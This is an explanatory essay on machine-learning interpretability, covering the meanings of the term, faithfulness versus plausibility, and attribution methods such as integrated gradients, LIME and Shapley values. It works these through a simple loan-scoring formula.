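# Choosing what to explain about a complex model: the meanings of interpretability and what human studies can settle

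## What there is to explain in a trained model

A machine-learning model is a function, learned from data, that turns an input into an output such as a label, a score or a piece of text. People who use a model or are affected by its decisions often want to know why it produced a particular output, and a research field called "interpretability" or "explainable AI" has developed in response. But "why" can mean several different questions, which depend on what the model contains, and a good answer to one can be useless to someone asking another.

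### The parts of a model

The input is what the model receives, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a prompt, or the figures on a loan application. The model combines the input with stored numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one quantity counts towards another. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a programmer choosing them by hand. It runs the model on a large collection of examples (the training data), computes a single number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. After that, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

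A model computes intermediate results between its input and output. These are its internal states, which researchers also call activations. The glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts them with the weights, which no longer change once the model is in use, while the activations take new values with each input. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), an attempt to settle where a model ends and the system around it begins, counts the weights as part of the model but leaves out the prompt and the activations. This matters for explanation because someone who has the complete model still has none of the values it computes on a particular case until they run it on that case.

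Most large models today are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple connected units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. These patterns emerge from training and are not written in by anyone, so there is no list of them.

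### Why people call a large network a black box

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes two senses of the phrase, as applied to models, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In the first, the owner keeps the model secret. An example is a proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, which, judging by its documentation, is not too complex to follow. In the second, the model is too complex for anyone to follow, including its owner.

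The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro online, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, but the model is still complex. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives its size as "3T-class", or around three trillion parameters. A person reading one parameter a second, without sleeping, would take about 95,000 years to finish.

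Even much smaller networks are too big to follow. In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues report that ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 300 years to produce one label. Gilpin and colleagues point out that a list of every operation and parameter would be a complete explanation of a network, but nobody could understand it. They regard the difficulty of making an explanation both complete and understandable as the central problem of the field. Watching the training does not solve this problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "learning opacity" to mean that a network's designers may not understand how it learns, even with full access to the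 learning process.

All this assumes a human reader. Under the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses, a process is opaque to someone who, given the kind of being they are, cannot know everything about it that matters. A network that is opaque to people might therefore be less opaque to a different kind of reader, and language models have recently become good enough to try. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems in which it had to build, change or analyse small networks by working on their weights, with no training and at most 50 runs of a network per problem. It solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the supplied weights alone determined the answer. Of the 243 failures,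 241 involved weights learned from data, and 228 also depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra was not given. Some of what people want to know about a model therefore depends on the data it will be used on as well as on its weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and without tools. Claude's local arithmetic was good. In a network trained on a well-known image collection, it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the output labels, Claude found the same grouping in its new place but misnamed every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with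 99.57% accuracy for a network trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs on tiny networks, so they are weak evidence about what a better-equipped reader could do, but they suggest that a reader can calculate correctly with a network's weights without knowing what they represent.

### A refusal with nothing hidden

Now take a model with none of these difficulties. A lender scores each applicant by the formula

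s = I − 2M − 1,

where I is income in units of £10,000 and M is the number of missed payments. The lender approves the loan when s is at least 0. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and two missed payments has I = 4 and M = 2, so

s = 4 − (2 × 2) − 1 = −1,

and the lender refuses.

The input here is the pair of values 4 and 2. The parameters are the weight of 1 on income, the weight of −2 on missed payments and the constant −1. The output is the score, which determines the decision. If the lender fitted the parameters to records of past borrowers, those records are the training data. The formula has little that could be called an internal state, only partial results such as 2M = 4.

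The applicant asks why. At least four questions could lie behind that word:

- Which inputs counted? The applicant wants an attribution, a set of numbers giving how much income and missed payments each contributed to the score.
- Which past cases gave the model its weights? The answer would be the influence of particular past borrowers, meaning how this applicant's score would change if the lender removed their records from the training data or counted them more or less heavily.
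- Does the model rely on something like "financial strain"? This calls for evidence about a concept, a property people can name, and whether any quantity inside the model corresponds to it and affects the score.
- What change would have brought approval? A counterfactual explanation would answer this, by describing an application close to the real one that the same model would have accepted.

Each question has its own target of explanation, which is the property of the model that the asker wants described. A loan applicant who plans to reapply next year can use advice about raising their income but gets little from a list of past borrowers. The list is more useful than the advice to an auditor who suspects that some of the old records were wrong.

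The lender could give the applicant only the formula, which is short and, in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, complete. But the applicant would still have to work out an answer from it, and nothing in it concerns the past borrowers. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar approach in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It said that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be appropriate.

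American credit rules show the element of choice more plainly, because they cover scoring systems that the lender may understand completely. A US creditor must give a refused applicant the principal reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it leaves open how the creditor picks them. The creditor may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average of everyone who applied. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal under the same formula. If an income of £40,000 is ordinary among all applicants but low among those who narrowly pass, income could be the first reason listed under the first method and not be listed at all under the second.

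Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare the principal reasons a lender gives for a refusal with counterfactual explanations and find "no natural way to choose" between them. Principal reasons tell applicants what the lender held against them, which fairness may require. A counterfactual tells them how to get a different decision next time, but it may leave out a factor that weighed heavily in the refusal. They also worry that a lender who chooses what to disclose can choose in its own interest.

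Although every weight in the loan formula is known, someone must still choose what to tell the applicant. Opacity makes that choice harder, because a lender with a trillion-parameter network cannot easily check any of the possible answers. Better ways of reading weights would help with the checking, but the lender would still have to decide which question to answer.

### One prediction or the whole model

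The applicant is asking about one refusal, while a regulator is more likely to ask how the lender's model treats applicants in general. Guidotti et al. (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, treat these as separate problems. Explaining an outcome means giving the reasons for the output on one input, while explaining the model means accounting for its whole logic, for example with a decision tree or a set of rules that imitates it. These are usually called "local" and "global" explanations, though *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also applies "local" to explanations that cover a group of similar inputs.

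For the loan formula, local and global explanations nearly coincide. A missed payment lowers every applicant's score by two points, as much as £20,000 of income raises it, so what holds near one applicant holds everywhere. Suppose instead that the lender ignored missed payments for anyone earning more than £80,000. "Missed payments lower the score" would still be true for an applicant on £40,000 and for everyone in a similar position, but it would be false as a description of the whole model. Large networks can have a great many such changes in behaviour. Local explanation is attractive because a few simple rules may describe a complicated model well enough near one input, but generalising from those rules is risky because the model may behave differently elsewhere. People can build towards a global account by collecting local ones, but only if they include cases from the places where the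 model's behaviour changes.

Gilpin and colleagues similarly distinguish how a network processes an input from what information it represents. Explaining the processing is like tracing one run of a computer program, and explaining the representation is like describing the program's data structures. The question about "financial strain" can call for either explanation. The applicant may want to know whether it played a part in this refusal, while the regulator may want to know whether the model encodes it at all.

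### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can address the right question about the right prediction and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. Other researchers had often conflated the two. The terms are not standard, and some writers prefer "fidelity" and "persuasiveness".

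If the lender's letter gave frequent changes of job as the reason for the refusal, many applicants would find that believable, but it would be false, because the formula has no input for employment. The opposite case, a faithful reason that seems baffling, comes up in the CFPB commentary. Under it, a creditor who uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. Its example is "age of automobile". A lender whose system scored the age of the applicant's car would have to give that reason and could not substitute a more plausible one.

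Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, that writes a justification for each output. The justification will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the model reached the output. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with some reasons, and believes that the model based its prediction on those reasons.

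Anyone can check the letter about the job changes by looking at the formula. An explanation of a large network cannot be checked this way, and asking people whether it seems right is no substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. A common way of scoring highlighted words also measures plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers compare the words an explanation picks out with the words that human annotators marked. A close match means that the explanation resembles one a person would give, but the model may have worked quite differently.

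Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect critics to find inputs on which any method goes wrong. They want ways to tell when a method is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for certain tasks or certain regions of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. The refused applicant could receive an accurate account of the score, believe it, and still not know whether to pay off a debt, look for a better-paid job or complain.

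## Why "interpretability" has no single definition

A lender that publishes the formula s = I − 2M − 1 can call its model interpretable. So can a competitor that uses a large neural network and shows each refused applicant the three past borrowers whom the network treats as most similar. Researchers use the word for both, although applicants to the two lenders would learn quite different things.

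In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton observed that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He argued that they share no definition, not even an unwritten one, and that their claims therefore only look scientific. Researchers want interpretability for different reasons and locate it in different properties of a model. If the word had a single meaning, those properties should match the reasons, but Lipton found that they often do not.

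### What people want from it

The usual score for a model depends only on its predictions and the correct answers. Anyone who also asks for interpretability must therefore want something the score doesn't measure. Lipton found five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transfer to new settings, informativeness and fairness.

Trust is itself ambiguous. If it means confidence that the model predicts accurately, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where they fail too, but someone should keep watching a model that fails on cases people find easy.

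People who want causality hope that a model will suggest hypotheses about the world, although models are trained only to find associations. People who want transfer hope that a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less care and the prediction would no longer be true.

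Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker more than the bare output, for example by showing a doctor similar past cases. Fairness includes being able to contest a decision, and to do that people need reasons that could be shown to be false. An explanation can meet one goal without meeting another. A list of similar patients might well inform a doctor about one case but leave the asthma problem hidden.

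### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton sorts the properties that researchers call interpretability into two groups. Transparency is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works. A post hoc explanation is information about a trained model's behaviour, and it need not show how the model produces that behaviour.

Transparency comes in three forms. A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole computation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and a researcher might show it by proving that training will always converge to a single solution.

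The loan formula has all three properties. An applicant can work out the score in their head, each weight has a plain meaning (a missed payment subtracts two points), and the mathematics of fitting a simple linear formula is well understood. But a model can have some of these properties without the others. If the lender adds 5,000 more inputs, nobody can step through the formula in a reasonable time, though each weight still has a meaning. If the lender instead replaces income with a statistical blend of 200 bank-account variables, the formula stays short, but one of its two inputs no longer means anything to the applicant. Lipton points out that linear models often need such heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work from raw data. Someone choosing between a linear model and a neural network may therefore have to give up either decomposability or algorithmic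 transparency.

Post hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, and maps of the pixels an output is most sensitive to. The competitor's list of similar borrowers is an explanation by example. All of these are attractive because people can apply them to an opaque model without making it less accurate.

### Hard cases

Lipton concludes that a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people often say that decision trees and linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A full tree with 20 questions on every path contains 2²⁰ − 1 questions, or just over a million, and a person could never take in the whole tree. A neural network with four inputs, one layer of three units and a single output has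 19 parameters, so a person could write it on a card and work through it with a calculator.

The tree still has an advantage, since following one path through it takes only 20 steps. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's size and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The tree may also be more decomposable, because each of its questions can be as plain as "Is the patient's blood pressure above 150?", while the three units in the middle of the network may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise.

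Linear weights raise a different difficulty. Lipton notes that the link between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives facts such as old age. Some invented figures show how. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine, and that it cuts the risk of flu from 16% to 12% among the old and from 6% to 2% among the young. A linear model that receives both facts about each person will learn

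risk (%) = 6 + (10 × old) − (4 × vaccinated),

where "old" and "vaccinated" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now remove age from the data. Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 96 old and 4 young ones catch flu, which makes 100. Of the 1,000 unvaccinated people, 32 old and 48 young ones do, which makes 80. The model becomes

risk (%) = 8 + (2 × vaccinated).

The weight on vaccination changed from −4 to +2, although the vaccine works as before. Both formulas are easy to simulate, and both weights correctly describe what their model does. But someone who read the shorter formula as a fact about vaccines would conclude that vaccines cause flu. A model can therefore be transparent in every part and still mislead someone who wants to learn about causes.

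If people are interpretable, it is only in the post hoc sense. They often explain their decisions, but nobody can step through the computation in a brain or say what each part of it means. Lipton writes that people may decide by one process and explain by another. Their explanations can also mislead. Lipton cites evidence that admissions staff who credit an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" are sometimes disguising racial or gender discrimination.

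In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) rejects the argument that explanation is too much to ask of machines because people cannot really explain themselves either. He points out that hardly anyone who makes this argument has stopped asking other people for their reasons. A linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but it cannot explain what its predictions depend on in the world. A human decision-maker is not simple but can often give that kind of explanation. Whether a loan formula is more interpretable than a loan officer therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant.

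### Definitions that start from a person

Two widely used definitions of interpretability depend on what the person receiving the explanation can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can give people an explanation, or some other presentation, that they can understand. They admit that explanation still lacks a formal definition and propose to work towards one through evidence, with tests ranging from trials with experts doing their real jobs to formal measures that involve no people. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

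These definitions can lead to different judgments, although they sound alike. The letter that wrongly attributed a refusal to frequent job changes might satisfy a literal reading of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because it presents something in understandable terms. It would not satisfy Miller's, because the applicant would come away with the wrong cause. Miller also separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. "People with your record often default" could justify a refusal even if the model had used entirely different information.

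Under Miller's definition, interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the observer, so the loan formula is more interpretable to an accountant than to someone who never learned algebra. Neither definition obviously covers algorithmic transparency, which concerns how training behaves rather than any particular decision.

### Why anyone needs an explanation

Nobody demands reasons for each output of a machine that sorts letters by postal code or of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people can do without explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Otherwise, they argue, the need for explanations comes from incompleteness in how the problem was specified. The system's builders wanted things they could not fully write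 down, so they could not train or test for them.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A lender with records of only 50 past borrowers would be unsure how much weight to give missed payments, but a statistician could estimate a range for that weight, and more records would narrow it. If a lender wants its decisions to be fair but cannot say exactly what fairness requires, its goal is incomplete, and it can't express what is missing as a margin of error or supply it by collecting more records.

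Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several ways such gaps arise. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Scientists cannot fully state what would count as the knowledge they want. A clinic's system might optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Sometimes people can state two goals exactly, such as privacy and accurate prediction, but still not know how much of one they must give up for the other.

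An explanation is supposed to show where what a model was trained to do differs from what people need from it. The pneumonia model predicted deaths in the data well, as its designers had asked. But a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could object at once, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about asthma.

This is a good argument for wanting explanations, but a weaker one for any particular explanation, which may not reveal the gap in the specification. A doctor who saw only similar past patients, for example, might never have noticed the asthma problem. The argument also implies that people who can write down what was missing may do better to do so and test for it than to ask for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly acknowledge this, noting that after researchers on fairness and privacy formalised their criteria, rigorous work flourished without any need for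 interpretability.

### Interpretability and explainability

Researchers also disagree about how interpretability relates to "explainability". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions in the literature:

- Interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and a model with transparent internals can explain its outputs by default.
- An explainable model is interpretable by default, but an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation.
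- The two words mean the same thing. Miller, for one, equates them outright.

The first two positions agree that every explainable model is interpretable, since this follows from calling interpretability a prerequisite for explainability. They disagree about the converse, whether seeing how a model works is enough to explain what it does. People who treat the words as synonyms cannot express that disagreement. Zhong lists Lipton under the first position, an odd fit because Lipton counts post hoc explanations that reveal no mechanism as a kind of interpretability. The survey was selective, so it cannot show how common each position is. Zhong also proposes new definitions of both words.

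Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretable" in another sense. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) contrasts interpretable models with explanations of black boxes, and calls the term "explanation" misleading. For Rudin, the competitor's list of similar borrowers would not make its network interpretable.

Even people with experience in the field seem to disagree about what interpretability means. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts who work on explaining language-processing systems. Seven said that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten associated interpretability with a model's internals, and ten said that explainability meant accounting for an output, regardless of how the model works inside. Practitioners used the terms fairly consistently,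 while academic researchers varied more, which may be surprising. The sample is too small to represent the field.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a different distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review of how physicists use the terms. They use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting what it has learned to existing scientific knowledge. For example, astronomers describe the density of a dark matter halo with simple formulas. They know how each parameter shapes the curve but not why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable but unexplained. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a model cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because scientists must identify something in a model's behaviour before they can connect it to physics.

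Most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees would presumably disagree, since they were willing to call an output explained without looking inside the model. The dispute is partly about words, because Gambhir and colleagues count probing a model from outside as a partial form of interpretation, while many of the interviewees would have called it explanation.

### The narrower term "mechanistic interpretability"

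Researchers have tried to avoid this ambiguity by coining a more exact phrase. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah introduced "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from maps of important pixels, which many researchers had come to distrust. Circuits are groups of connected units that together carry out a task.

In its strict technical sense, the phrase covers research that finds causal mechanisms among a network's internal states. This excludes studies that only test a model's inputs and outputs, or that only show a correlation between an internal state and a property of the input. In a standard example, a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Researchers found components that search for an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires the complete causal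 path from input to output. That definition would exclude this example, because the explanation leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

Meanwhile, other people began using "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found it applied to any research that looks at a model's internals, to any work by members of a particular research community, and to the whole field of interpretability. The second use depends on who wrote a paper rather than what they did. All this happened within about four years. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has since proposed another strict definition, which requires explanations to be causal, mechanistic and falsifiable.

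Gambhir and colleagues choose not to narrow the general term this way. They argue that understanding a model's structure also depends on whether people can query it, read its code and find out how its developers trained it. Outsiders cannot understand even a model with a simple mechanism if it is kept secret.

### Fixing the word, dropping it or qualifying it

The most ambitious response is a single formal definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same answer. In the first, the model computes an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer. With the loan formula, the first route goes from the values 4 and 2 to a score of −1, which means "refused". In the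 second, an applicant who hears "income of £40,000, two missed payments" must also conclude "refused". If the routes agree on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable to that user.

This definition is clear and accounts for both the observer and the degree of interpretability. Checking it by brute force is infeasible for all but tiny models, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 10-by-10 images of black or white pixels, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for conditions that shorten the check. A deeper problem is that the definition requires only matching answers. An applicant who had memorised a table of every possible decision would pass without knowing why missed payments mattered. The definition therefore covers the ability to predict a model but leaves out much of what Lipton meant by decomposability. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the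 formal conditions for interpretability as open.

Philosophers have defined the word differently. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) treats interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one. The paper argues that neural networks are already explainable, because a longer and more complicated explanation is still an explanation, even if it is harder to understand. On this account, the sum 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 explains the refusal, and "your missed payments lowered your score by four points" is an interpretation of that explanation. Both proposals are careful and they don't contradict each other, but they give the word different meanings. The first makes interpretability a relation between a model and a user, and the second makes it a relation between two explanations.

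The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a given technical property captures it. She also argues that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. They may be able to achieve those ends without interpreting an algorithm, but they will overlook such solutions if they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem. She would therefore rather people discuss the ends directly, where possible, than keep looking for a definition. For example, a lender worried about discriminating against women could compare how often it refuses men and women with similar records, without looking inside its network.

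Krishnan reverses the incompleteness argument: once people say what they were missing, much of the demand for explanation may go away. Her advice to name the end instead of asking for interpretability seems right wherever people can name it. But some ends are no clearer than "interpretability", as Lipton found with trust. A lender can test only for the kinds of discrimination it has thought of, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that some biases become apparent only after the fact. A rejected loan applicant with a legal right to reasons wants the explanation itself. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's case for other solutions compelling, but reply that it gives no reason to abandon definitions, especially while people keep confusing the terms.

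The remaining option is to keep "interpretability" as an umbrella term. *EIS II* defends a deliberately broad use, in which knowing that a dataset is biased and knowing which circuit produces a behaviour both count if they help people learn or do what they want. It cites Krishnan in support, on the grounds that a narrow definition would be arbitrary given those goals. A term this broad is safe only under Lipton's condition that anyone who claims interpretability must say which kind. People can demonstrate a form of transparency directly, but those who offer post hoc explanations should state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they achieve it.

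Qualifying the word in this way looks like the best of the three responses. It keeps Krishnan's demand that people state their goals, but doesn't assume that they can always test for those goals without an explanation. But it relies on researchers to keep stating which sense they mean, and the short history of "mechanistic" suggests that many will not.

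## Influential inputs as the explanation

"Which inputs counted?" looks like the easiest of the four questions the refused loan applicant might be asking, because the formula s = I − 2M − 1 has only two inputs and the applicant can see both weights. For a model f with inputs x₁ to x_d, an attribution is a list of numbers φ₁ to φ_d, one for each input. The larger a number's absolute value, the more that input counted. For pixels, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heatmap called a saliency map, and for words, they highlight the words.

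But "counted" is ambiguous even in a formula this short. Five common attribution methods give the refused applicant several different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, such as what to compare the input with, and that its numbers are meaningful only relative to them.

### Five methods and one refusal

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed:

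φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Kim, in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, explains this without calculus. You imagine changing one pixel a little, see how much the prediction changes, and do the same for every other pixel. For the loan formula, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for missed payments for every applicant. It shows how another £10,000 of income or another missed payment would change an applicant's score, but not how much their actual income contributed to it.

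Gradient times input brings in the actual values:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The applicant has I = 4 and M = 2, so income gets 4 × 1 = 4 and missed payments get 2 × (−2) = −4, which are the amounts their terms add to the score. Adding the constant of −1 gives a total of −1.

Integrated gradients explains a difference instead of a total. The user picks a reference input x′, also called a baseline. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

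φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The gradient of the loan formula is the same everywhere, so each input's average gradient equals its weight. Suppose the reference is an applicant with I = 5 and M = 0, who scores 4. Income then contributes (4 − 5) × 1 = −1 and missed payments contribute (2 − 0) × (−2) = −4. The sum is −5, which equals the real applicant's score of −1 minus the reference's score of 4. With a reference of I = 2 and M = 0, who scores 1, income contributes (4 − 2) × 1 = +2 and missed payments still contribute −4. Changing the reference has changed the sign of income's contribution, although the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same.

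Averaging matters when the model isn't linear. Suppose the lender stops counting income above £60,000. For an applicant on £70,000, the gradient for income is 0, because a slightly higher or lower income wouldn't change the score, and gradient times input is 0 too. But on the path from a reference income of £20,000, the slope is 1 for the first four-fifths and 0 for the rest. Integrated gradients therefore gives income 5 × 0.8 = 4, the number of points it added.

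LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input. It generates many inputs z in the neighbourhood of x, runs the model on each, and chooses the weights b that minimise

average of (f(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b_d z_d)² + λ(b₁² + … + b_d²)

The attributions are the weights b₁ to b_d, and the term with λ discourages large ones. The full method has refinements, such as counting nearer samples more heavily. With λ = 0, LIME recovers exactly 1 and −2 from the loan formula. With the £60,000 cap, the weight on income depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For the applicant on £70,000, samples at incomes of 6, 7 and 8 give a weight of 0, but samples at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 give 0.2, because one of them lies below the cap.

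Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the others keep their reference values. If all inputs start at their reference values and switch to their real values one at a time, the Shapley value of input i is the change in the output when i switches, averaged over all possible orders.

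The order makes no difference for the plain loan formula, so Shapley values equal integrated gradients, but it matters when inputs interact. The earlier lender that ignores missed payments for anyone earning more than £80,000 gives an applicant with I = 9 and M = 2 a score of 8. The reference, with I = 5 and M = 0, scores 4. If income switches first, the score rises from 4 to 8 and the missed payments then change nothing. If missed payments switch first, the score falls from 4 to 0, and income then raises it to 8. The average changes over the two orders are +6 for income and −2 for missed payments.

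This result is odd, because the lender ignored this applicant's missed payments. The −2 comes entirely from an imaginary person on £50,000 with two missed payments, created by mixing the applicant with the reference. Sarpong and Commey point out that such mixtures can be unlike anything in the data. An alternative version averages the model's output over realistic cases that share the known values, but it gives different attributions whenever the inputs are correlated. Computing Shapley values exactly is also generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, because d inputs have 2^d subsets. Some models, such as decision trees, allow a shortcut, but the popular SHAP tools often estimate the values from samples.

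For the original applicant, with I = 4 and M = 2, the methods give these answers:

| Method | What the numbers measure | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME with λ = 0 | Change in the score per extra unit | +1 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | Amount each term adds to the score | +4 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, from I = 5, M = 0 | Difference from a better-paid applicant with no missed payments | −1 | −4 |
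| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, from I = 2, M = 0 | Difference from a worse-paid applicant with no missed payments | +2 | −4 |

Every row is correct. An applicant wondering whether to look for a better-paid job needs the first row. An applicant who asks why a colleague on £50,000 got a loan needs the third, and the fourth would badly mislead them. American lenders make the same choice when they pick a comparison group for their principal reasons.

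A reference is harder to choose for images and text, which have no obvious equivalent of "an ordinary applicant". Researchers commonly use a black image, a blurred copy, the average of the data, or random training examples. Each has side effects. For example, integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black reference every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relied on that pixel being black.

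Faithfulness tests do not always show which method to use. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that also uses a reference, on networks that plan delivery routes. The test altered the stop that an attribution ranked highest and checked whether the network's decision changed. The three methods' average success rates across six networks were within two percentage points of one another, but the methods highlighted different kinds of input.

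### Saliency maps that survived scrambled weights

Researchers often judged the saliency maps of image classifiers by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. In the other, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

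Guided backpropagation did worst, because its maps barely changed when the weights were random. It computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these maps by a coarser one taken from a late layer, and its results barely changed either. The plain gradient and the coarser map alone (Grad-CAM) did change. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

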